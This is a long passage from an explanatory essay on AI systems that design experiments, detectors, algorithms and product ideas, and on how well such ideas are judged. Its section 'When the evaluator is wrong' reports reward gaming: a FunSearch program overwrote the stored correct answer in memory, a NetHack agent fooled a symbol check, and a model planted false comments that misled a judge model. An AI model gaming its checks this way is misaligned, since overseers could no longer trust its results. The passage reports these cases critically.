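Krenn later worked on a much larger machine, the gravitational wave detector. Each LIGO detector in the United States splits laser light between two perpendicular four-kilometre arms. A gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by a minute amount, which shows up when the beams meet again. Physicists had designed every detector of this type themselves, using computers mostly to tune details such as laser power.

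Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, wanted the computer to choose the layout as well. This is difficult because a mirror is either present or absent, so a program can't move from one layout to another in small steps. Even ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts. The team used a grid of beam splitters with mirrors on every side, in which each mirror can vary from almost perfectly reflective to fully transparent. A fully transparent mirror has the same effect as no mirror, so the program could change the layout by adjusting continuous settings. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these settings.

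The program, called Urania, started from thousands of random settings, improved many of them in parallel, and occasionally tried removing parts that made no difference. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Progress came in jumps separated by long periods of little change. The team compared the results with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, after tuning more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each type of signal, so a new design could do better only if its layout was better. Fifty designs outperformed Voyager in this comparison.

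The largest gain was for the signals that follow a collision of two neutron stars, where the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. It could therefore detect the same event from 4.1 times as far away. The volume of space a detector covers grows with the cube of that distance, so the design would detect nearly 70 times as many collisions (4.1³ is about 69).

All of these figures come from simulation. The program kept the parts within realistic limits. The simulation included quantum noise and laser noise, and the team analysed heat noise separately. The team thinks most of the designs would fit into LIGO's existing sites without drastic changes, but nobody has yet built a full detector from any of them.

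### Language models as the source of variation

Melvin varied its designs at random, which works for optical parts because almost any arrangement of them does something. It works much less well for computer programs, because most random changes break them. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to make the changes instead. Their system, FunSearch, showed the model some of the best programs so far, asked for a better one, then ran and scored the result.

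They tried it on the long-standing mathematical problem of finding the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The model's programs ranked the points, and a fixed procedure built a set from the ranking. Dharna and colleagues quote Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, on how the team then improved the search. The search had produced a high-scoring program that treated certain points as interchangeable. The team noticed this symmetry when they read the program, guessed that larger sets might share it, and restricted the search to symmetrical sets. This gave the biggest improvement in the known lower bound for twenty years.

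AlphaEvolve, the successor, can rewrite hundreds of lines of code in any programming language (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies an evaluator and a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a stored program, gives it to the language model along with other good attempts and their scores, and prompts it for specific edits. It then runs the edited program, scores it and stores the result. The results got clearly worse when the team made the model start from the original program every time, and also when they used only a small language model, so the gains depended on both the repeated selection and the model's knowledge.

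The best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The standard way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve got this down to 48 for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Some methods need even fewer, but they don't carry over to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote an existing search program in 15 steps, and the rewritten program found the 48-multiplication method.

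The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, most of which came from outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. Some improvements were tiny. One lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

A result from Google's data centres is easier to follow. When a new job arrives, software has to choose a machine for it. A bad choice can leave a machine with plenty of free memory but no processor time to go with it, so that the memory sits idle. AlphaEvolve found this formula for scoring each machine:

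score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. For example, a job might need 4 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Another has 5 processors and 20 gigabytes free, so c is 0.8, m is 0.2 and the score is −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. On the second machine, the job would have left 16 gigabytes of memory free but only one processor to use them.

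Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then introduced it everywhere. Google measured the savings at an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a key calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by an average of 23 percent, which cut the total training time by 1 percent.

Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) lists newer results. The system cut by 20 percent the extra writing that one of Google's databases does when it stores data. It proposed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier, conventionally optimised ones, and Google used them to simulate molecules on its Willow quantum processor. It also made a logistics company's routes 10.4 percent more efficient. These figures come from Google DeepMind, which had every reason to choose good examples.

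Other groups have built open versions, so the method doesn't depend on Google. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another. That system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 test problems and, with the same budget, beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9.

Users still have to build the evaluator, which can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve in their own fields spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often noticed missing requirements only after looking at early results. A language model widens the search to nearly any design that code can express, so designs can fail in more ways that users didn't think to rule out.

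### Chips

In 2025, AlphaEvolve made its first, modest contribution to hardware by finding unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a TPU, Google's own type of AI chip. The chip's designers checked and accepted the change, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other software Google runs later in the design process independently found the same saving.

A year later Google DeepMind made a stronger claim. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of its next generation of TPUs. Chip designers rarely take risks with silicon because mistakes are expensive to fix, so Google's decision is some evidence that the circuit is good. But the announcement gives no measurements and doesn't describe the circuit, so outsiders can't judge how surprising it was.

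Radio chip design is a more open example. In December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, with colleagues in India, published a method for designing the metal structures that guide very high-frequency signals around a chip. Engineers normally start from a familiar shape and adjust it. With the new method, they specify what the circuit should do, and the computer divides the area into small squares and chooses which ones to fill with metal. Fully simulating a pattern is slow, so the group trained a neural network to predict the result, which cut the design time to minutes. They had chips made, including a broadband amplifier, and measured whether they met the specifications. The patterns look almost random, and Sengupta said that people can't really understand them and that the method still makes mistakes that human designers have to correct.

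### Speed or insight

Robert Fickler, now a professor of physics, worked with Krenn on Melvin's first experiment. He told Quanta Magazine that he thought Melvin's advance had more to do with speed than with creative insight. "I felt we could have come up with it as well," he said, though he added that they hadn't.

Fickler has a point, because Melvin had no understanding of optics. People wrote its rules, chose its components and defined success, and the program then combined the components mostly at random. But speed alone can't explain the result. To try all 10^15 configurations in 150 hours, Melvin would have needed to test nearly two billion every second, which no notebook computer could do. It must have sampled a tiny fraction of them, and it still found 51 that worked. Good designs therefore can't have been very rare, so it is odd that several trained physicists missed them for months.

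Krenn's supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, thought the physicists had missed the experiment because it was asymmetrical. The state they wanted was symmetrical, and they had apparently been looking for symmetrical arrangements without realising it. If he was right, Melvin's advantage was that it arranged parts at random and so didn't share this bias. This isn't insight in the usual sense, but it solved a problem that the physicists might not have solved with more time.

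Another of Melvin's results is harder to attribute to speed. Krenn had given the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three possible colours (the actual experiments used a property other than colour). He therefore expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. When he came back a week later, Melvin had found a state with 10. He told Dharna and colleagues that this should have been completely impossible with the parts he had allowed. After days of discussion with Zeilinger, he understood why it was possible. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In Melvin's arrangement, either the first crystal or the second produced all the photons. Nothing in the experiment could reveal which, and this uncertainty could itself be entangled.

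The physicist Leonard Mandel had used the same trick in a famous experiment in the early 1990s, which Krenn hadn't known about. So the effect wasn't new, but nobody had connected it with producing complex entanglement. Krenn and his colleagues then worked out the general principle by hand and published it. He says none of them invented the paper's central idea, and they only analysed what the computer had shown them. This seems a little too modest, because Melvin produced one arrangement that happened to work, and the physicists recognised it as an instance of a general principle. They later noticed that the number of ways to combine photon sources matched a known sequence in graph theory, which gave them a new way to design experiments.

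One of the detector designs added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at LIGO, told Quanta Magazine that his team needed months to understand it. They concluded that it probably relied on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but no one had tried in an experiment. "We really needed the AI," he said. Most of the designs that Krenn and colleagues examined fed laser light in from the far ends of the two arms instead of splitting a single beam at the corner. One of these used two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager uses one 152-watt laser.

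Fickler's judgement is fair for many of Melvin's 51 experiments and most of AlphaEvolve's published results, which a patient expert might well have found, but not for the ten-dimensional state or the ring. In both cases somebody had known the underlying physics for decades, and the experts still didn't think of using it. The programs found the effects without the older work, because the effects follow from the equations in the simulator, whether or not anyone has worked them out. But this kind of search can't use an effect that the simulator leaves out. Thompson's circuit could use such an effect because his evaluator was a real chip.

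In all these cases, people saw what a surprising result could be used for, which depends on whether they can understand the result. Krenn's group has been trying to make such results easier to understand. In February 2026 it presented a system that writes computer code for the experiments instead of just listing the parts, so that researchers can follow how a design works (University of Tübingen, *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*, 2026).

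### When the evaluator is wrong

A search favors high scores, and exploiting an error in the evaluator can be the easiest way to get one. FunSearch sometimes produced programs that exploited such errors. Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that one program found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Other programs returned the wrong type of number, or hit special cases that the scoring code handled badly. Such errors are fairly easy to fix once somebody notices them, for example by running the evaluator where the program can't reach it.

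A missing constraint is harder to spot, because the design does what the evaluator measures. A team from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a program to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in place inside a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists hadn't thought possible. But it did this partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again. No engineer would have tried it, so no one had thought to rule it out. The team then successfully retrained the program without access to those coils.

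Testing under too few conditions causes similar trouble. Thompson's circuit is an extreme case, since he tested it in only one place. Krenn and colleagues had a milder form of the problem with the detectors. They calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies across each range because using fewer often led to pathological solutions. Presumably, with fewer, a design could do well at the frequencies the program checked and badly at those in between.

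More capable systems don't necessarily avoid these problems, and may find faults that weaker ones missed. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to play the video game NetHack and earned a reward for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. It got the reward 40 percent of the time, more often than any earlier program, but it never left the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters look like the Oracle, and the scoring code checked only for the Oracle's symbol. The researchers suspected that their program found the trick because it explored better than earlier ones.

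Search therefore works best where the evaluator is exact, or where people can check the winning designs with a test the search couldn't exploit. Anyone can verify with algebra whether a method for multiplying matrices gives the right product. Google's scheduling formula had to work on new data and then in real data centres. NASA's antenna had to work in the laboratory as well as in the simulator. The radio chips had to work once they were built, which was an especially important test because the neural network that guided their design can make errors.

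Many design goals have no exact evaluator, so researchers sometimes use a second language model as the judge. One system used a language model to write programming puzzles that needed particular skills, and another to label the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding false comments about which skills a puzzle needed, and the second based its labels on the comments and ignored the code. The researchers solved this by removing the comments before giving the puzzles to the second model.

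It can be hard to tell at first whether a surprising result is a discovery or an exploit. When Melvin reported a state that Krenn believed impossible, the natural explanation was an error in his simulator. If he had assumed so, he would have dismissed the program's most important discovery.

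## Design ideas from language models

A simulator can score a bent wire automatically, but most inventions begin as a written description, and a person has to decide whether the idea deserves months of work. Language models can write thousands of these descriptions for little money. To test their quality, researchers have mostly mixed the models' ideas with people's and asked judges to score them all without knowing where each came from.

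### Research ideas on paper and in practice

In the first large comparison of human and AI research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers $300 each to write a research proposal within ten days. Each proposal had to describe a new way of wording or ordering the instructions given to a language model, for a purpose such as reducing bias or improving its mathematics. The AI proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. It searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and ranked the ones that weren't duplicates by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that judges couldn't recognise the AI proposals by their prose.

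A panel of 79 researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three tests. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The contest was a little unfair to the human researchers. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas, whereas the AI proposals were selected from thousands. The judges also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with this sorting 56 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. The judges' overall scores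 correlated with how exciting they found an idea, but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from those topics. They could change details of the experiments, such as which dataset to use, but not the method itself. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing whether an idea came from a person or an AI.

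| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, result | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures at first, but lower on all four by the end. Their scores fell significantly further, so it's fairly certain that the AI's lead disappeared. It's less certain that the human ideas turned out better. If every review counts as separate evidence, the human ideas were significantly ahead on everything except novelty. But four or five reviews of the same project aren't really separate, and when Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the final differences was significant.

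Bad execution probably doesn't explain the drop. The people working on AI ideas spent somewhat less time on them (94 hours against 113), but reviewers thought both groups of projects followed the original ideas about equally closely and gave their code the same average score. The AI also tended to propose experiments that were too expensive to run. In six projects, the plan was for human experts or native speakers to assess a large number of results, and the researchers used an automatic check instead. One of these proposals had excited a reviewer because it promised an analysis with real native speakers. But the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six projects out.

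The main reason seems to be that the first judges had to imagine the results. Several wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked, and scored it more or less on that assumption. The later reviewers could see whether it worked. They also noticed problems that hardly anyone had raised at the proposal stage, such as a method that used far too much computing power or had only beaten very weak alternatives. This hurt people's ideas much less. Perhaps researchers have seen many of their own ideas fail and don't write down similar ones, though the study didn't test this.

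All of these ideas were about prompting, and the AI ones all came from a June 2024 model, so the results are poor evidence of what current models can do. They are better evidence of how well experts can judge ideas in advance. The experts read detailed proposals in their own field, yet their scores before the work was done were only weakly related to the scores afterward.

### Inventing products

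In 2026 two studies made similar comparisons for consumer products, which are closer to technology than prompts are. Neither study involved building any of the products.

Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asked 140 adults to invent a new feature for each of ten everyday products, including a backpack, a car and a sofa. Some people received a random source of inspiration with each product, such as a cactus or a hospital, and had to apply one of its properties to the product. The others had to think of something users needed and propose a way to provide it. Each condition produced 700 human ideas. Seven language models did the same tasks, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, rewrote all the ideas in a sentence or two. About 1,000 other people then rated the ideas from 1 to 5, with around ten people rating each idea.

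When the task was to meet a need, human ideas averaged 2.57 for originality, and every model scored higher. With a random source of inspiration, the human average rose to 2.93. The best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, reached 3.83 and 3.76, and every model except Llama 3.3 was reliably ahead of people. Raters also found the models' ideas more useful and more worth investing in, but the human ideas more feasible.

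An originality score on its own doesn't mean much, because the ideas that raters scored as more original tended to score much lower for feasibility (a correlation of −0.74). Raters judged a phone that produces enough wind to blow a person away to be one of the most original ideas in the study. People's original ideas were often impractical in this way. Among the most original tenth of ideas inspired by a random source, the human ideas roughly matched the models' for originality but scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness. One of these human ideas was a pickle-inspired desk that is green, smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed.

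The models used their sources differently than people did. Given a pickle and a car, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed paint containing tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. Given a cactus and a backpack, people suggested thorns to keep thieves away, and a model suggested fine spines that collect drinking water from the air. One of the researchers rated all 1,400 ideas on how much they drew on the way the source works rather than how it looks. Most of the models' ideas were near the top of this scale, and most of the human ideas were near the bottom.

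This is the most encouraging result in the study for anyone who hopes AI can invent. In Arthur's account, invention means linking a purpose to an effect, and the models' ideas at least included borrowed effects. But the scale doesn't measure whether a borrowed effect would work. For example, brine would be a very bad ingredient for car paint because salt water makes steel rust faster.

The random sources helped people almost regardless of how distant the source was from the product, but on average they didn't help the models. The two best models benefited only in the more distant half of the pairings, and only by about 0.12 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that models already draw on distant ideas without help, since their training text is thousands of times larger than what a person reads and hears in a lifetime. If so, the kind of gap that separated physicists from engineers before the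 maser is less of an obstacle for models than for people.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) set the more commercial task of coming up with a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. They randomly selected 200 ideas from those business students had produced for a course in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They got another 200 from the 2023 version of GPT-4, half of them after showing it six ideas that had done well in earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, from "definitely would not" (scored as 0 percent) to "definitely would" (100 percent).

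The students' ideas averaged 40.4 percent, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4 percent without examples and 49.3 percent with them. The difference was larger among the most popular ideas, with 35 of the top 40 coming from GPT-4 and 5 from students. More persuasive wording doesn't seem to explain this, because when GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, their scores hardly changed.

The students scored slightly higher on novelty, at 40.6 percent against 36.7 and 36.1. Several differences between the studies may explain why this seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' result. GPT-4 was two years older than the best models in the other study, and its prompt hadn't asked for novelty. The human competitors were also stronger, since they were students on an innovation course rather than members of the public. In both studies, the raters could compare ideas only with products they knew. An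 idea that is new to twenty college students may have been in shops for years, so neither study shows that any idea was historically creative in Boden's sense.

### Many good ideas, few different ones

A company collecting product ideas usually wants one excellent product and can discard the other ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore care more about the best idea than the average one. The best idea tends to be better when there are more ideas, when their average quality is higher, or when their quality varies more. A source whose ideas are good on average can still be a poor place to find an excellent one if its ideas are too alike.

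Suppose a company collects one product idea from each of 20 people, and each idea has a 10 percent chance of being a hit. The company can expect two hits on average. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent, so the chance of at least one hit is 88 percent. Now suppose the company instead gets 20 ideas from a language model, each with a 15 percent chance. It can expect three hits on average, and if the ideas were all different, the chance of at least one would be 96 percent.

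But perhaps the 20 ideas are four concepts in five versions each, and all five versions of a concept succeed or fail together. The company would still average three hits, because a concept that works produces five at once, but its chance of getting at least one would fall to 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 percent. Anyone who rated the ideas one at a time would prefer the model's list, yet the company would be much more likely to find a product among the people's ideas.

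Real lists from language models do have this problem. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 ideas on each research topic, but only about 200 per topic were not near-duplicates of earlier ones, even though the prompt listed its previous titles and told it not to repeat those ideas. The share of new ideas kept falling as it wrote more. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's products were more alike than the students'. They also found less variety in the AI ideas in data from all three other studies of AI and creativity that they analysed, though the difference ranged from small to very large.

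A likely cause is that training rewards models for choosing probable words, and the most probable answer to a question about products for students is much the same every time. Asking again often gives the same concept in different words.

Similarity between ideas would matter more if it extended across models from different companies, because two rival firms could ask different models for ideas and get the same product. *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that found a lot of similarity across AI models on creativity tests. But Terwiesch and colleagues found that combining ideas from different companies' models produced a more varied set than one company's model did, which couldn't happen if the models all had the same ideas. The models' ideas seem to overlap more than people's do, but not completely.

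Several other methods also made the ideas more varied, some almost as varied as people's. Newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Telling the model to reason in steps also helped, as did giving it a different imaginary personality or design constraint each time. Having people name the unmet needs and letting the AI think of solutions worked particularly well. This division of labour makes sense if people's lives differ more than a model's answers do.

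The simplest remedy is to ask for more ideas. In the example above, the model would need 13 different concepts to match the 20 people's 88 percent chance of a hit. Even if only one idea in twenty were new, 260 ideas would be enough, and they would cost very little. Terwiesch and colleagues found that as they increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the ideas covered more of the range of possible products, until they covered almost as much as people's ideas did. The AI still had trouble producing ideas in some of the areas that people had explored.

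All of these measurements of variety depend on software that turns each idea into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats two ideas as similar if their lists are close. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with ideas for washing clothes using less water. Cleaning with pressurised carbon dioxide and cleaning with very hot pressurised water rely on the same basic mechanism, but their embeddings may be far apart because their descriptions use different words. Two ideas that both mention microbubbles may have close embeddings, even though in one the bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away, and in the other ultrasound shakes the bubbles until they knock the dirt loose.

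Counts based on embeddings partly reflect vocabulary rather than the technological concepts an engineer would count, so the figure of 200 different ideas out of 4,000 could be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues built a measure that first separates each idea's purpose, mechanism and materials, and it matched the judgements of 12 experts 31 percent better than the best embedding method they tried. The finding that AI ideas are less varied is more secure, because Terwiesch and colleagues found it in every dataset they examined, using several measures of variety. But those measures could all share the same weakness if they start from the same kind of embedding.

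### Familiar by default

Models may give familiar answers because they can't give unfamiliar ones, or only because nobody told them to. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) introduced a test that helps separate these two explanations. The test is based on a task from the psychologist Thomas Ward, who asked people to imagine creatures from another planet. Most people drew on animals they knew and described something with legs and two matching sides.

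Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen gave the task to ten current models, which each wrote 180 descriptions. Three other language models checked ten features of every creature, such as how it moves, senses and reproduces. A feature earned a point only if it worked differently from how it usually does on Earth. For example, a creature that rolls earned a point for movement, but one that walks on six legs did not, because it still walks. Average scores ranged from 3.28 out of 10 for GPT-6 Luna to 6.55 for Ministral 3 14B, a small model that anyone can download. A group of 100 people did the simplest version of the task, and on each of the ten features, the models on average departed from Earth's animals more often than the people did.

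The comparison with people is weaker than it seems because the scoring favors long descriptions. Any feature that a description doesn't mention scores zero. The people typically finished in about 11 minutes for modest pay, and they might have invented stranger animals if they had written more.

The instructions strongly affected the scores. When the prompt simply asked for a creature on an alien planet, GPT-6 Astra scored 3.07 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26. When it asked for one as different as possible from any creature on Earth, they scored 9.61 and 9.82. These models can clearly depart from the familiar pattern, but they follow it by default. Telling them to be different is an easy fix if difference is the only goal.

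AlienBench measures how far a creature departs from one particular set of expectations, which is only part of novelty. It doesn't measure usefulness, which matters for technology. Short thick legs might be an excellent design on a planet with ten times Earth's gravity, but they would earn no points. The benchmark also doesn't measure variety, because it scores each creature separately. A model that described the same floating crystal colony every time could get a perfect score.

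### Taking knowledge away

D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) made models that had almost no knowledge of the subject they had to invent for. They suspected that too much knowledge of standard solutions makes models fall back on them. Their preprint, *The Value of Not Knowing*, comes from Lila Sciences, an AI startup.

They removed the knowledge in two ways. The cleaner method was to train a model from scratch on text that didn't mention the topic. The researchers and a language model drew up lists of words and rules, and a filter discarded every piece of text that matched. When the topic was dental hygiene, for example, they wanted to remove toothpaste but not every mention of fluoride, which has many other uses and which the model might conceivably rediscover as a treatment for teeth. Training from scratch is expensive, so they did this only with models of about 1 billion parameters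 (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are much smaller than leading models.

The method for models of 7 billion parameters relied on gradual forgetting, a fault that developers normally try to avoid, in which a model loses knowledge of a topic after training for a long time without seeing it. The method took a model already trained on ordinary text and kept training it on filtered examples, for two or three more rounds than usual, until it did badly on a test of the topic. The model retained the basic words but had lost much of the detail.

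Each of these "naive" models then proposed 32 solutions to each of three problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model with normal knowledge, acted as a mentor and developed the proposals. It tended to replace strange ideas with conventional ones, so the researchers instructed it to stick to the original. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored everything for novelty, usefulness and feasibility.

When the problem was cleaning teeth, the small model with normal knowledge suggested ideas such as a floss holder and a Bluetooth toothbrush. The naive model suggested a mouth-cleaning drone and a "tongue stone", which the user pushes around the mouth with the tongue. The judge rated the naive model's ideas as more novel but less feasible. After the mentor had worked on them, they were as feasible as the other model's ideas and still more novel. The mentor gave the tongue stone a porous coating containing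 a mineral that resembles tooth enamel.

The larger naive models also scored higher for novelty on dental hygiene, vaccination and neuroevolution (using evolutionary search to design neural networks). One of these models suggested a patch that measures exposure to viruses. The mentor turned it into a lapel pin with a biological sensor that would record exposures and help measure how well vaccines work. Telling a normal model to pretend it had never heard of the topic didn't have the same effect. The small normal model often answered by defining a toothbrush, or ignored the instruction.

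The method failed when the subject was too hard for the model. With 1 billion parameters, the naive model was no better than the normal one at neuroevolution, because both produced little beyond general advice about machine learning. (Nautilus reports this as a failure on neuroevolution in general, but the larger model succeeded.) With 7 billion parameters, the method failed on backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each number in a neural network should change during training. The naive model's ideas differed from the normal model's but weren't better.

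The preprint mentions the Wright brothers as outsiders who succeeded without formal training. They are a poor example of ignorance helping invention, though, because they made progress by doubting published figures that they had relied on themselves. A model that had never been given those figures could not have made progress that way.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues have a better example in InnoCentive, a service where organisations post research problems they haven't been able to solve. An earlier study found that people were more likely to solve a problem if it was further from their own field. But those people were experts in other fields, and they brought methods that the insiders didn't have. A model with 7 billion parameters has little expertise in any field, which fits with its failure on the harder topic. A much larger model with one field removed would be a fairer test, and D'Ambrosio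 and colleagues want to see that experiment most.

So far, the evidence that naive models have better ideas comes from scores given by one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In 2024 Si and colleagues found that language models were barely better than chance at telling highly rated research ideas from poorly rated ones, and the best was right 53 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna is much newer and may be a better judge, but nobody has tested whether a tongue stone cleans teeth.

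### What ratings can and can't settle

Ratings are useful when the raters already know what matters. Students know roughly what they would like to own, and researchers often know whether an idea has been tried. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that a proposal wasn't new. Ratings can also be consistent. When Liu and colleagues split their raters into two random halves, the halves largely agreed on which product ideas were original and which were feasible.

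But raters can agree with each other and still be wrong about how a device would behave. The backpack that collects drinking water from the air sounds plausible because some cacti get water this way, but their spines catch droplets of fog, which have already condensed. Condensing a litre of water from clear air releases about 2.4 million joules of heat. To collect that much over an eight-hour walk, the backpack would have to get rid of more than 80 watts from a surface colder than the air around it, which spines can't do without a refrigerator. Someone with a physics textbook could work this out. It would take a field test to find out whether the backpack would collect enough water in fog to be worth carrying, whether the spines would clog with dirt, and whether the water would be safe to drink.

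Trials answer such questions, but they cost a lot more than reviews. Si and colleagues paid $25 for each review of a proposal. To have an idea carried out, they paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an average project, even though the experiments needed only a computer. If ideas cost almost nothing and trials cost thousands of dollars, choosing which ideas to try becomes the bottleneck.

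Language models have so far been less impressive at choosing ideas than at proposing them. Zhang and colleagues tested three older OpenAI models and found that they beat people at thinking of unusual uses for a brick or a newspaper, but made more errors than people when picking the most creative idea from several. People aren't very good at choosing either, judging by how weakly the research proposals' scores were related to the results. The difficulty of choosing also undermines the simple remedy for sameness, which is to ask for more ideas. A company that asks a model for 260 ideas to be sure of 13 different concepts still has to work out which ones to build, and testing all 260 the way Si and colleagues did would cost about $690,000.

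## Whether AI has formed new concepts of its own

Every study of rated ideas began with a person asking for something, such as a product for students or a new way to word a prompt. A sceptic can accept all the results and still say that machines only answer questions people set, using concepts people already had. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) makes a careful version of this claim. It grants that AI has made huge breakthroughs in applied science, such as AlphaFold's predictions of how proteins fold, but classes them as computation on well-understood problems. It argues that better evidence of understanding would be a new concept that people could grasp once it was explained, and then build on. In June 2025 its author knew of no language model that had produced one, but there is a lot more to examine now.

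### Lovelace's objection

The claim that machines can't originate ideas is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She thought it might one day compose elaborate music, but in her view the ideas would still come from people.

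The objection assumes that a machine only follows its instructions, and that whoever wrote them already had any idea the machine produces. Alan Turing mostly attacked the second assumption. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950, explaining that people don't immediately see everything that follows from what they know. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing the best move. Krenn, for example, wrote the rules for Melvin, the program that designed quantum experiments, and still thought one of its results was impossible.

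A defender of Lovelace could say that the person who finds the result surprising performs the creative act. Turing replied that this is also true when the surprise comes from a book or another person. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown from something a teacher taught them.

The assumption about instructions also fits current AI poorly. Nobody writes the steps a language model follows to draft a proof, because training sets them by adjusting billions of numbers. The objection still holds in part, since people choose what to train the model for and usually ask the question.

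### A machine trained on the past

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that a language model would reject the idea behind a breakthrough. The model learns from what people have written and treats ideas that fit those writings as likely. Just before a breakthrough, most of what has been written on the subject is wrong, so the model would rate the correct idea as improbable.

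Felin and Holweg's main example is human flight. By 1900 many attempts had failed, Otto Lilienthal had died after crashing one of his gliders, and Lord Kelvin had said he had no faith in flying machines. The Wright brothers went ahead anyway. Felin and Holweg think it can be reasonable to hold a belief that existing data don't support, if the believer has a theory about what is missing and can run experiments to create new data.

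The argument is weakest in claiming that the record would have led a model to reject flight. The record was mixed, and the Wright brothers relied on it themselves. In 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution to ask what he should read. A model trained on the same material would have been trained on Lilienthal's tables as well as Kelvin's doubts. A system can also try an idea that it rates as unlikely to work.

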